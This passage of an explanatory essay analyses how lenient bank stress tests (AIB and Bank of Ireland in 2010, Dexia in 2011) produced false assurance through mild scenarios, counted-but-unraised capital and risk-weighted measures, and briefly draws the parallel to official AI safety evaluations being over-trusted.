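# False assurance from lenient bank stress tests and what it means for official AI safety evaluations

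## What a bank stress test measures and what a pass means

In a supervisory stress test, a bank supervisor estimates whether banks would stay solvent in a specified bad economic scenario. The scenario might be a deep recession with mass unemployment and collapsing house prices. The supervisor estimates how much each bank would lose and checks whether enough of the owners' money would be left. US authorities ran a public test in 2009, during a financial crisis, and European supervisors soon published their own. The tests have since become routine. The latest test by the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, covered 32 large banks.

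Most published stress test results are reassuring, but some of that reassurance has been wrong. In 2010 and 2011, European supervisors published tests that cleared Irish banks and the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia months before those banks needed rescue.

### Capital, risk weights and liquidity

A bank takes money from depositors and other lenders and puts it into loans, bonds and other assets. Its capital is the owners' money, equal to the value of those assets minus what the bank owes. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets lose value but it still owes the same amount, so the loss reduces its capital. If losses exceed its capital, the bank owes more than its assets are worth and is insolvent. Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, that the common phrase "holding" capital is misleading. Capital is a source of funding, like deposits, except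 that the bank never has to repay it. A bank can therefore have plenty of capital but hardly any cash.

Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out when depositors and lenders ask for their money. Banks make loans that run for years and fund them partly with deposits that customers can withdraw today, so even a solvent bank can run out of cash if enough customers leave at once. Weak capital and weak liquidity can also worsen each other. Farag and colleagues explain that doubts about a bank's capital can set off withdrawals, and that a bank that sells assets in a hurry to meet withdrawals may take losses that reduce its capital.

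How much capital a bank needs depends on what it owns. Regulators use two ratios to measure whether it has enough. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total that counts each asset in proportion to an official estimate of its risk.

A hypothetical bank has assets of 1,000 and capital of 40. It owns 400 of government bonds with a risk weight of zero, 400 of mortgages with a weight of 50%, and 200 of business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 200 + 200 = 400. Its capital ratio is 40 ÷ 400, or 10%, and its leverage ratio is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%.

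Risk weights are useful because a bank full of credit card debt needs more capital than a bank of the same size full of government bonds, and a leverage ratio treats them alike. But the weights are estimates, and the capital ratio depends on them. The invented bank's bonds add nothing to the denominator of its capital ratio, yet a 10% fall in their value would cost it 40, which is all the capital it has. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) gives protection against errors in measuring risk as a reason to keep a leverage requirement alongside the risk-weighted one.

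The two measures can differ widely for real banks. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Charles Schwab, a brokerage and banking group, had a capital ratio of 36.1%, while Ally, a big car lender, had one of 11.7%. (Both figures use Tier 1 capital, one of the standard definitions of capital.) Schwab looks three times as strong on that measure, though the two banks' leverage ratios were almost the same, at 9.3% and 9.2%. Schwab may well be the safer of the two, but the case for thinking so depends almost entirely on the risk weights.

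The definition of capital and the way a bank values its assets also matter later on. Core Tier 1 is stricter than Tier 1 because it leaves out most hybrid instruments, which are part debt and part equity and absorb losses less reliably. A bank values its trading book, the assets it holds for sale, at market prices, and its banking book, the assets it intends to keep, mostly at cost. If the invented bank keeps its bonds in the banking book, their price can fall by 10% without changing its reported capital. Farag and colleagues note that in such cases the accounts overstate a bank's ability to absorb losses.

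### A stress test from start to finish

The supervisor first chooses an adverse scenario, a path for growth, unemployment, property prices and interest rates over the next two or three years. In its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices would fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%, while interest rates fell. The scenario is hypothetical, not a forecast. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro area banks, aims for conditions that are severe yet plausible, according to its *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025). Many scenarios would fit that description, but the official test uses only one. The ECB acknowledges this limitation and requires banks to run further tests of their own.

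The next step is to estimate losses. For many kinds of loan, the Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework* multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the loan that the bank then fails to recover and by the amount outstanding. Suppose that in the scenario 10% of the invented bank's business loans default and it loses 60% of each. It loses 200 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 12 on those loans. Suppose also that 5% of its mortgages default and it loses 40% of each, because falling house prices have reduced the value of the collateral. It loses 400 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 8 on the mortgages. Total losses are 20.

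The bank still earns interest and fees during the recession, and the supervisor subtracts these earnings, after running costs, from the losses. If they come to 8, the net loss is 12.

A stress test result depends on projected income as well as projected losses, though readers tend to overlook the income. In the 2026 US test, the banks' projected losses were $708 billion, a figure the Federal Reserve put near the top of its press release. Their projected revenue after running costs was $719 billion, which left them $1.2 billion ahead before tax once they had also topped up their reserves against bad loans. In the 2011 European test, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), credit losses took 3.7 percentage points off the banks' combined capital ratio and profits put about 3.7 points back. A supervisor who overestimates earnings can therefore pass a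 weak bank just as easily as one who underestimates defaults.

The supervisor then subtracts the net loss from capital and recalculates the ratio. The invented bank has 40 − 12 = 28 left. If its risk-weighted assets stay at 400, its capital ratio is 7%.

The assumption that risk-weighted assets do not change matters, because borrowers become riskier in a recession and these assets can rise even when the bank makes no new loans. In the 2011 European test, higher risk-weighted assets lowered the combined capital ratio by 1.1 percentage points. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, generally assumes that they stay constant. For the invented bank, an increase in risk-weighted assets from 400 to 470 would push the ratio just below 6%.

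The last component is the pass mark, the capital ratio a bank must still have when the scenario ends. The Federal Reserve also checks the ratio in each quarter of the scenario. European supervisors set the pass mark at a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6% in 2010 and at a ratio of 5% in 2011, using the stricter Core Tier 1 measure. The invented bank would pass a 6% mark by one percentage point.

| | Before the test | Net loss of 12 | Net loss of 17 |
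|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Risk-weighted assets (fixed) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Capital ratio | 10% | 7% | 5.75% |
| Result against a 6% pass mark | – | Pass | Fail |
| Leverage ratio (assets fixed at 1,000) | 4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

Small changes in the supervisor's assumptions would turn this pass into a fail. A net loss of 16 would leave the bank exactly at the pass mark, and a loss of 17 would put it below. The net loss would rise from 12 to 17 if the supervisor assumed that the bank loses 65% of each defaulted mortgage instead of 40%. It would also reach 17 if the supervisor kept the original losses but cut the bank's earnings from 8 to 3. Either change equals half a percent of the bank's total assets, and a reasonable person might defend either set of numbers.

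The bottom row of the table is more worrying because it shows that the bank's owners had put up only 4 for every 100 of assets while the bank was reporting a capital ratio of 10%. After the scenario, the 4 falls to 2.8. US rules set a minimum of 3% for one version of the leverage ratio, and a supervisor who used 3% as the pass mark would have failed this bank on the same scenario with the same losses. The European Banking Authority's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025) reports a similar outcome, in which all the participating banks stayed above their risk-weighted requirement under the adverse scenario but one breached its leverage requirement.

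None of these calculations includes liquidity. The five ratios the Federal Reserve reports from its test are all capital ratios. If depositors withdrew 300 from the invented bank in a week, the result above would not change.

Officials have become wary of the word "pass". The ECB insists that its test is not a "pass-or-fail" exercise, and the European Banking Authority's *The EBA publishes the results of its 2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025) states that there is no predefined threshold. Supervisors use the results to help decide how much capital each bank must have. The United States made a similar move in 2020. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr recounts in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the Federal Reserve could previously object to the capital plan of a bank that did poorly and restrict its payments to shareholders. Since 2020, the projected losses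 have fed into the bank's capital requirement. Barr thinks that tying the test to the requirement may have made the test less valuable. The change matters less than it might seem to outside readers, because they will still take an announcement that every bank stayed above its minimum to mean that every bank passed.

### Three claims in one announcement

What they take a pass to mean is another matter. Readers run together three claims:

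1. This bank would survive this scenario, on this measure.
2. This bank is sound.
3. The banking system is safe.

Passing a stress test is direct evidence only that a bank would survive the test's scenario on the chosen measure, provided the models and the bank's data are right. To conclude that the bank is sound, a reader must also assume that it would survive quite different scenarios, that its assets are worth roughly what its accounts show, that other sensible measures would give the same answer, and that its depositors will keep their money there.

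A banking system can be unsafe even if each tested bank is sound. The 2025 EU test covered 64 banks, which hold only 75% of the sector's assets. For those banks, the ECB's method holds each balance sheet constant and leaves out how trouble at one institution spreads to others. Much of the severity of a real crisis comes from banks selling assets, stopping lending and pulling money out of one another.

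Official announcements easily move from a narrow claim about the test to a broad one about the banking system. In its press release on the latest test, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in that year's hypothetical recession, a careful claim about one scenario and one kind of measure. In the same release, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that the results "underscore the strength of the banking system". Her predecessor, Barr, was more guarded in June 2023, a few months after several US banks had collapsed. He also called the system strong, but added that the test was "only one way to measure that strength" (Federal Reserve, 2023).

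Supervisors publish stress test results partly because they want people to draw wider conclusions from them, so readers who do so aren't simply being careless. The Reserve Bank of Australia describes the aim of publication as reducing uncertainty about individual banks and improving confidence in the banking system as a whole. These conclusions have some basis, since supervisors see confidential data that investors do not, and a bank that passes a harsh test is more likely to be sound than one that fails it. The problem is that readers can infer too much from one result.

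A false pass occurs when an unsafe bank passes the test, and a false fail occurs when a safe bank fails it. A false fail also does harm, because the owners have to raise capital the bank did not need and frightened depositors may start a run on it. With the same models and scenario, a supervisor can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. A pass mark of 8% would catch more weak banks, but it would also fail the invented bank, whether or not it was safe.

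False passes are hard to count. If a fragile bank passes and ten good years follow, the mistake never becomes visible. A later failure doesn't prove that the bank was unsafe on the day of the test either, since the cause may have been a disaster that no supervisor could reasonably have asked it to withstand. Calling a result a false pass requires showing that the bank was already weak when it was tested.

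False assurance is confidence in an official result beyond what the test can support. It depends on what people believe about the result, so it can occur even when the result is correct. Suppose a bank passes a stress test and would in fact survive a recession. A company treasurer who takes the pass as proof that the bank could also survive a run has false assurance, even though the test was sound. Conversely, a false pass gives no assurance if nobody believes it.

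Governments have begun to test AI systems, and other people will want to rely on the results, so the same question now arises for AI. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Like a stress test, it covers the situations the testers chose and the measures they could apply, but the public is likely to want to know something much broader, whether the system is safe. Certification goes further. It is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a standard, and others may rely on it. An official evaluation can come to be treated as a certificate even if nobody decided that it should be one. People who work on AI policy already look to banking for guidance. *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, by the law professor Kathryn Judge, sets out the history of bank stress tests for a Microsoft project on testing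 AI. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an American AI regulator should ideally have the same structure as the Federal Reserve, though it expresses doubt that this is feasible.

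## How a mild scenario cleared the Irish banks in 2010

On 23 July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. The two Irish banks tested, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, both passed. By the end of November, Ireland had turned to the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue worth €85 billion, and the Central Bank of Ireland had ordered both banks to raise more capital.

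The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the EU's national supervisors, coordinated the test. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) lists the assumptions for each country, so readers can work out how a bank as weak as AIB passed.

### Seven failures out of 91

The test started from the banks' balance sheets at the end of 2009 and covered the next two years. To pass, a bank needed a Tier 1 capital ratio of at least 6% at the end of 2011, against a legal minimum of 4%. National supervisors picked banks starting with the largest, until they had covered at least half of their country's banking sector. Most of the big cross-border banks estimated losses with their own models, and their supervisors reviewed the results. For simpler banks, supervisors generally relied on default and loss figures from the ECB.

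In the adverse scenario, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 10.3% to 9.2%. Seven banks ended below 6%: five Spanish savings banks, Germany's Hypo Real Estate and Greece's ATEbank. Their combined shortfall was €3.5 billion. Analysts had expected about that many failures, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*, but some had predicted a shortfall as high as €90 billion.

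### An adverse scenario without much of a recession

The EU economy had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. In the adverse scenario, it stayed the same size in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011. CEBS considered this severe enough because it followed such a bad year and left output about three percentage points below the main forecast over the two years.

That reasoning has some merit, since borrowers who have just been through a deep recession have few reserves left. But the adverse scenario in CEBS's 2009 test was much harsher. In that scenario, German output fell by 3.1% in 2010 and British output by 2.9%. In the 2010 test's adverse scenario, German output grew by 0.2% that year and British output fell by 0.2%. The forecasts had improved between the two tests, and the adverse scenario had improved with them. A supervisor who defines a bad outcome by its distance from the forecast will run a milder test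 whenever the forecast improves.

CEBS was also generous about income. In the two-year adverse scenario, the banks lost €566 billion but earned €508 billion before those losses, enough to cover 90% of them. Their 2011 earnings in the scenario were only 4.4% lower than their 2009 earnings. CEBS set no specific limits on the income banks could assume, although national supervisors challenged the forecasts. The scenario's higher interest rates also helped some banks earn more.

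CEBS also counted €169.6 billion of capital that governments had put into 34 of the banks. (In its press release of the same day, CEBS (2010) gave the figures as about €197 billion and 38 banks.) Counting this capital is defensible, because it absorbs losses as well as private capital does, and without it the combined ratio would still have been about 8%. But government support added between 0.1 and 11.1 percentage points to individual banks' ratios. A pass for a bank at the upper end depended heavily on its government's ability to pay, and investors were already worried about several European governments. CEBS nonetheless assumed that no EU government would default, which mattered more for Dexia.

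Finally, CEBS did not directly test liquidity. It assumed that tensions between banks would raise three-month interest rates by 1.25 percentage points. In the scenario, banks therefore paid more to borrow but could always get the money.

### The Irish figures

Irish output had fallen by 7.1% in 2009. In the adverse scenario it fell by another 2.1% in 2010 and then grew by 1.0% in 2011.

Property prices mattered at least as much to a banking system that had lent so much against property. CEBS took the price paths from national supervisors because Europe had no consistent property price data to model centrally. Going by the order in which CEBS lists countries, Irish house prices fell by 17% in 2010 and 5% in 2011 in the adverse scenario, and commercial property prices by 17% and 8%. That is 21% for homes and 24% for commercial property over the two years. The main forecast already had them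 falling by 15% and 19%, so the adverse scenario added only about six points to the fall in house prices and four or five to the fall in commercial property prices.

House prices fell further than the adverse scenario assumed. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) estimated that they fell by 15.5% in 2010, and the bank's *PCAR 2011 Review* (2012) put the fall in 2011 at 16.7%, which makes about 30% over the two years. ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks* reported a smaller 2010 fall of 10.8%, from the property firm Knight Frank. Even on that figure, the two-year fall was 26%, still worse than the scenario. Commercial property fell by about 23%, almost exactly what the scenario had assumed. CEBS had described its assumptions as extreme and not very likely.

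The ECB's default figures look even stranger. In the adverse scenario, the probability of an Irish company defaulting rose by 21.7% between 2009 and 2011, compared with 61.3% for the euro area, 113.1% for Spain and 364.8% for Greece. The probability of default on Irish mortgages rose by only 3.6%, compared with 20.8% for the euro area.

These percentages are relative to a starting level, however, and Ireland's was presumably high. Suppose that in 2009 a typical euro area company had a 2% chance of defaulting within a year and an Irish one had a 6% chance. A 61.3% increase raises the first to 3.2%, and a 21.7% increase raises the second to 7.3%. Both have then risen by nearly the same amount, 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points.

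CEBS did not publish the starting levels, so it is unclear how much of the gap they explain. For the Irish and euro area increases to be equal in percentage points, Irish companies would have to start with a default probability 2.8 times the euro area's, and Irish mortgages with one 5.8 times the euro area's. The company figure seems plausible after the year Ireland had just had, but the mortgage figure is harder to believe. The scenario itself probably explains some of the rest. It assumed that Ireland would already be recovering in 2011, with output growing and unemployment falling, while the euro area economy as a whole would still be shrinking. The ECB calculated default probabilities from output, unemployment and long-term interest rates, so the assumed recovery held down the Irish ones.

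The ECB's figures were not binding. DW's *Stress tests* (2010) reported that, according to the Central Bank of Ireland, the Irish authorities had applied higher loss rates than CEBS required. So the low default figures indicate how mild the scenario was for Ireland, but they do not explain why AIB passed.

### The €7.4 billion that AIB had not raised

AIB's own results come much closer to an explanation. AIB (2010) reported that it had €8.5 billion of Tier 1 capital at the end of 2009 and a capital ratio of 7.0%. Over the two years of the adverse scenario it would earn €0.9 billion and lose €9.8 billion on its loans. That should have left it with less than nothing:

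8.5 + 0.9 − 9.8 = −0.4

Yet AIB reported that it would finish with €5.3 billion of capital and a ratio of 7.2%, slightly higher than before the stress. Losses from a shock to government bonds then lowered the ratio to 6.5%, and AIB passed with €352 million to spare.

AIB came out of the European stress test's two-year slump with a higher capital ratio than it started with. In March 2010, after their own stress test, the Prudential Capital Assessment Review (PCAR), the Irish authorities had told AIB to raise €7.4 billion of new equity by the end of the year. CEBS allowed banks to count capital raisings and sales of businesses that they had publicly announced before 1 July, so AIB's pass assumed that its plan would succeed. RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* pointed this out on the day and added that the government might have to make up any shortfall. AIB did not publish a full reconciliation,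 and tax and gains on sales would also have played a part, but about €5.7 billion of its final capital had to come from somewhere other than its existing capital and expected income.

AIB's risk-weighted assets also shrank in the test, from €121.6 billion to €73.8 billion, presumably because it planned to sell foreign businesses and transfer many of its property loans to a state agency. It is reasonable to stop counting a loan's risk once the loan has gone, but on 23 July much of this was still only planned. AIB did not announce the sale of its Polish bank, worth about €2.5 billion in capital, until September (AIB, 2010). If its risk-weighted assets had stayed at €121.6 billion, AIB's capital ratio at the end of the test would have been just under 4%.

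The loss estimate was also modest. In the adverse scenario, AIB lost an average of €4.9 billion a year on its loans, less than the €5.4 billion it had actually lost in 2009.

Bank of Ireland, by contrast, had already raised the €2.9 billion that the test counted, and it passed with a ratio of 7.1%.

On the day, the Central Bank of Ireland announced that both banks met the requirements and needed no additional capital "beyond the requirement set in March 2010" (Central Bank of Ireland, *Press Releases July–December*, 2010). The statement was accurate and went on to mention AIB's capital plan, but "no additional capital" excluded the €7.4 billion that AIB still had to find to meet the March requirement.

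A year later, the European Banking Authority, which had replaced CEBS, reported that AIB's Core Tier 1 ratio in the adverse scenario would be −2.8% without that year's capital measures and 10.0% with them. A similar pair of figures in July 2010 would have given readers most of the information they needed.

### From the pass to the rescue

The first bad news came on 30 September, when the Central Bank of Ireland told AIB to raise another €3 billion. The National Asset Management Agency (NAMA), a state agency, was taking over the banks' property loans at a discount to their face value, known as a haircut. In March, the Irish authorities had calculated AIB's capital needs using the haircut on the first batch of loans, but later haircuts turned out to be larger.

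On the same day it estimated that Anglo Irish Bank, a property lender, would need €29.3 billion of capital in total, plus another €5 billion in a severe scenario. The government had already put in €23 billion by the end of August. The European test results in July showed that every Irish bank tested had passed, but the test had not covered Anglo, the most expensive failure in the Irish banking system. CEBS required the test to cover only half of each country's banking sector, and in Ireland AIB and Bank of Ireland were enough to meet that requirement.

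Meanwhile the banks were losing their funding. According to the Central Bank of Ireland, investors lost confidence in the Irish government's debt from the middle of 2010, and in the banks' debt along with it. Big depositors and bondholders took their money out as it fell due, even though the government had guaranteed it. At the end of 2010, AIB, Bank of Ireland and two smaller lenders, EBS and Irish Life & Permanent, had €255.6 billion of loans and only €142.1 billion of deposits. They had filled the gap by borrowing in the markets, and once that money left they depended on central banks. The Central Bank wrote that this shortage of liquidity "precipitated the Irish banking crisis".

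On 28 November, the Central Bank of Ireland raised the minimum Core Tier 1 ratio for the four banks to 10.5% and told AIB, Bank of Ireland and EBS to reach 12% by the end of February. AIB still had to raise €9.8 billion. Bank of Ireland, which had met its March requirement, needed another €2.2 billion.

### The second test

As part of the rescue, Ireland agreed to test its banks again. The Central Bank of Ireland concluded that investors did not believe its earlier capital figures, so it hired BlackRock Solutions to estimate the losses and the Boston Consulting Group to check BlackRock's work. BlackRock did not see the banks' own estimates for the new test.

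BlackRock went through individual loan files and reassessed from scratch three-quarters, by value, of the corporate and commercial property loans above €50 million. It based its mortgage loss estimates largely on how much each borrower owed relative to the value of the home, while the banks had given more weight to employment. Irish lenders had rarely repossessed homes, but BlackRock assumed they would start to do so about as often as British lenders did. The Central Bank wanted cautious estimates that were not influenced by Ireland's mild loan losses in earlier downturns.

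Using BlackRock's work, the Central Bank calculated that in the stress scenario the four banks would lose €27.7 billion on loans that defaulted by the end of 2013, including losses that came after that date. The banks' own forecast was €22.2 billion. Nearly all of the difference was in property loans. The Central Bank's estimate was about 50% higher than the banks' for mortgages and 55% higher for commercial property. The banks had forecast larger losses than the Central Bank on other lending to companies.

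The capital calculation then went as follows, in billions of euros:

| | |
|---|---|
| Core Tier 1 capital at the end of 2010 | 13.3 |
| Provisions already set aside for bad loans | +9.9 |
| Operating profit over three years | +3.9 |
| Capital increases completed since the end of 2010 | +3.5 |
| Loan losses | −27.7 |
| Losses on selling assets | −13.2 |
| Capital left at the end of 2013 | −10.3 |
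| Capital needed for a ratio of 6% | 8.4 |
| Shortfall | 18.7 |

The Central Bank added a buffer of €5.3 billion, partly to cover losses after 2013, which brought the total to €24.0 billion. AIB needed €13.3 billion of this and Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion.

| | European test, July 2010 | Irish test, March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Irish banks covered | AIB, Bank of Ireland | AIB, Bank of Ireland, EBS, Irish Life & Permanent |
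| Irish output | −2.1% (2010), +1.0% (2011) | −1.6% (2011), +0.3% (2012), +1.4% (2013) |
| House prices | −17%, −5% | −17.4%, −18.8%, +0.5% |
| Commercial property prices | −17%, −8% | −22%, +1.5%, +1.5% |
| Who estimated loan losses | Banks and national supervisors | BlackRock, with the Central Bank converting its figures |
| Horizon | Two years | Three years, plus a buffer for later losses |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 | 6% Core Tier 1 under stress, 10.5% in the base case |
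| Liquidity | Not directly tested | Separate review that set funding targets |
| New capital required | None beyond the March 2010 requirement | €24.0 billion |

Irish output fell only slightly more in the second scenario, by 1.3% after two years compared with 1.1% in the first. The main difference was in house prices, which fell by about a third in the second scenario, from a level that was already lower.

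The stricter pass mark had a limited effect. Each percentage point added about €1.4 billion to the four banks' combined shortfall, and with a pass mark of zero they would still have been €10.3 billion short. A more serious objection to the comparison is that the €13.2 billion of losses on asset sales came from a policy decision. The authorities wanted the banks to shrink and depend less on market funding, which meant selling loans at a loss. Without those losses, the banks would have finished with about €2.9 billion of capital, still far short of the €8.4 billion they needed to pass. That figure overstates their strength, since they would have kept the loans and the risk that came with them. Because some of the €24.0 billion paid for a smaller and safer banking system, the total is not a measure of what CEBS missed.

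### Did Ireland simply get worse after July?

Ireland's position deteriorated in the autumn after the July test, and a test that uses figures from the end of 2009 will miss some of that. The obvious defence of the test is that a supervisor can't be blamed for what happens afterwards.

The Irish economy did better in 2010 than the adverse scenario had assumed, which weakens this defence. The Central Bank of Ireland estimated that output fell by 0.2% that year, against 2.1% in the scenario and 1.4% even in the main forecast. House prices fell by 15.5% and commercial property prices by 13%, against 17% for both in the scenario. According to the stress test, AIB could get through worse conditions than these with capital to spare.

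The market's view of Irish debt did get worse, and so did the official estimate of what the banks' property loans were worth. The first was a real change, and it hurt the banks through liquidity, which CEBS had left out of the test. The second was largely a correction. The banks had made the loans years earlier and still held them when the test began, so NAMA's larger haircuts mostly reflected a better estimate of their value, although falling property prices may explain part of the increase.

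Michael Schroeder, an economist at the Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim, offered DW a narrower defence, arguing that the Irish crisis did not invalidate the test because supervisors had examined the banks as they stood, after they had passed some of their problems to the government. He added that testing each bank on its own would miss what happens when the whole system comes under pressure. His account of what CEBS did is fair.

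Ireland's domestic stress test was also too optimistic. Before the European results came out in July, Patrick Honohan, the governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, said that AIB and Bank of Ireland had already passed tougher tests at home, according to The Irish Times' *Stress tests conducted on AIB, BoI*. The domestic test had at least found that AIB needed €7.4 billion, but the authorities had to raise that figure in September, in November and again in March.

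AIB's result meets the standard for a false pass because the bank was already weak when it was tested. Its supervisor had told it to raise €7.4 billion, and it had not yet done so. Bank of Ireland is harder to classify because it had raised the capital its supervisor asked for, and its later losses were lower than the second test had allowed for.

### How the 2011 estimate held up

The Central Bank of Ireland went back to its 2011 figures after 18 months, halfway through the test's three-year horizon. It found that by the end of June 2012 the banks had recognised €11.3 billion of new loan losses, which was 12% more than the base case had allowed for the full three years and 63% of the amount in the stress case. AIB had used up 82% of its stress-case allowance, and Bank of Ireland 36%. The Central Bank warned against projecting these figures forward, because its new rules had probably made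 the banks recognise losses sooner.

The estimate of losses on asset sales looked far too high by comparison. The banks had lost €3.4 billion, against €13.2 billion in the stress case, partly because they sold loans for better prices than the test had assumed. But the government had also cancelled a planned transfer of smaller property loans to NAMA, and Irish Life & Permanent's banking business had barely started selling.

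If the new capital is excluded, the banks were roughly halfway between the base case and the stress case. The stress case was therefore worse than what happened, as it should be, but not wildly so. Bad loans remained a problem for years. AIB (2016) reported that it still had €29 billion of impaired loans in December 2013, when the test's horizon ended. Part of its 2011 rescue money had come as contingent capital, debt that would turn into equity if the bank got into serious trouble again. In July 2016 AIB paid the state €1.8 billion to redeem that debt.

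## How the choice of measure cleared Dexia in 2011

On 15 July 2011, a year after the Irish banks passed, European supervisors published the results of another stress test. They reported that Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, would have a capital ratio of 10.4% after the adverse scenario, well above the pass mark of 5%. Only 11 of the 90 banks did better. On 10 October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments announced that they were breaking Dexia up.

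Dexia could probably have survived the recession in the scenario, and it would have passed under a considerably harsher one, because the capital ratio did not measure what threatened it. AIB, by contrast, passed in 2010 because the test counted capital it had not yet raised.

### Eight failures, or twenty

The pass mark was a Core Tier 1 ratio of 5% at the end of 2012. According to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), the banks' Tier 1 capital was 17% larger than their Core Tier 1 capital, so for an average bank the 5% mark was about as demanding as the 6% Tier 1 mark of 2010. But the scenario was harsher than in 2010, with output ending four percentage points below the main forecast and banks setting aside about €200 billion for bad loans in each of two years, as much as in 2009.

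Eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion, and another 16 had capital ratios between 5% and 6%. Banks could count capital raised by the end of April 2011, which included about €50 billion raised since January. Without that €50 billion, 20 banks would have failed, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. The stress test had a real benefit, since the prospect of failing in public had evidently pushed weak banks to raise capital.

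The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011) put Dexia's capital ratio at 12.1% before the stress and 10.4% after it, and confirmed that Dexia met the benchmark. Dexia announced the same day that it did not need to raise capital.

### One bank, two ratios

A French and a Belgian lender to local governments merged in 1996 to form Dexia. It made decades-long loans to towns and regions, bought large amounts of government bonds, and funded much of this with short-term market borrowing. When that borrowing dried up in 2008, Dexia received €6 billion of new capital, mostly from the Belgian and French states, and government guarantees for its debts. The bank then shrank. France's public audit court, the Cour des comptes, found in *Dexia* (2013) that it had cut its short-term funding needs from €260 billion in October 2008 to €96 billion in June 2011.

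*Dexia* (Whitbeck, 2013), a study written at the business school HEC Paris, gives the figures needed to calculate the bank's capital and leverage ratios. At the end of 2010, Dexia had total assets of €566.7 billion and risk-weighted assets of €140.8 billion.

| Measure of capital | Divided by risk-weighted assets | Divided by total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital reported by Dexia, €18.4 billion | 13.1% | 3.3% |
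| Core Tier 1 capital counted in the test, €17.0 billion | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Equity in Dexia's accounts, €10.7 billion | 7.6% | 1.9% |

The test started from the 12.1% in the middle row, while the leverage ratio at the bottom right is only 1.9%. The ratio is lower still without goodwill and other intangible assets, which are little use for absorbing losses. *Placing EU Banks under Undue Stress* (Lannoo, 2011) put tangible equity at less than 2% of assets. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England pushes for early move on leverage ratio* reports that the Bank used Dexia as a cautionary example in December 2011 and calculated its leverage at 60 times its equity, which implies a ratio of about 1.7%.

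Risk weights account for most of the difference. Under European rules, euro area government bonds had a risk weight of zero and French local authority debt had a weight of 20%. Dexia's risk-weighted assets were therefore only 25% of its total assets, compared with 41% for all 90 banks together. According to the Cour des comptes, a rule change in January 2008 had cut Dexia's risk-weighted assets by more than €40 billion.

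The low weights had some justification, since towns rarely default. Dexia reported in its *Template for bank specific publication of the stress test outputs* (2010) that it lost 0.43% on its lending to companies and 0.37% on its lending to households and small customers in 2009, a terrible year for most lenders.

The other part of the gap comes from the definition of capital. By the end of 2010 Dexia had €10.3 billion of losses, mainly from falls in the market prices of its bonds, that had reduced the equity in its accounts but not its profits. Regulators did not deduct such losses from Core Tier 1 capital. If they had deducted all €10.3 billion from the €17.0 billion, Dexia would have had €6.7 billion left, or 4.8% of its risk-weighted assets, and would have been below the pass mark before the scenario began. The 4.8% is lower than the 7.6% in the table because Core Tier 1 also excludes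 goodwill and similar items.

That calculation is crude, and a respectable argument against it is that a bank that keeps a bond until the borrower repays it gets its money back whatever the market price does in the meantime. Luc Coene, the governor of the National Bank of Belgium, made this argument after the rescue. The financial news agency MNI reported his view that most of Dexia's assets had no fundamental problem and that the bank would probably not lose money on them if it held them to maturity, but that they ran for so long that nobody would finance them in the markets of the time. A bank that cannot finance its bonds cannot hold them to maturity, so their market price matters.

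The zero weights on government bonds probably did not decide the result by themselves. The Cour des comptes, using data from the stress test, put Dexia's government bonds at €57.5 billion. If all of them had a weight of zero and regulators had raised it to 100%, Dexia's starting ratio would have fallen from 12.1% to 8.6%. Subtracting the 1.7 points it lost in the scenario leaves 6.9%, still a comfortable pass.

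### Would a leverage test have caught it?

Lannoo, who ran the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, wanted the EU to judge banks on the ratio of tangible equity to total assets. He called the calculations behind the Core Tier 1 ratio "non-transparent, unintelligible and prone to misuse". Dexia is a very good example of the problem he described.

This example is slightly weaker than it looks. A leverage ratio can use any of the three measures of capital in the table, and with Core Tier 1 capital Dexia's was 3.0%, so whether it met a 3% pass mark would have depended on rounding. Only the ratio that included the unrealised losses made Dexia's weakness obvious.

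A leverage test would also have flagged other banks. In figures for 2009 that Whitbeck takes from a study by Ayadi, Arbak and De Groen, Dexia's equity was 2.1% of its assets, half the median for large European banks. Deutsche Bank's was lower, at 1.7%, but it did not need a rescue in 2011. A supervisor who relied on this ratio alone would have judged Deutsche Bank the riskier of the two.

The leverage ratio would still have been valuable alongside the risk-weighted capital ratio. Regulators would have found it hard to present Dexia as the twelfth strongest of 90 banks while also publishing that its owners had put up 1.9% of its assets. But neither ratio measures how a bank borrows, and Dexia failed because of how it borrowed.

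### Government bonds that could not default

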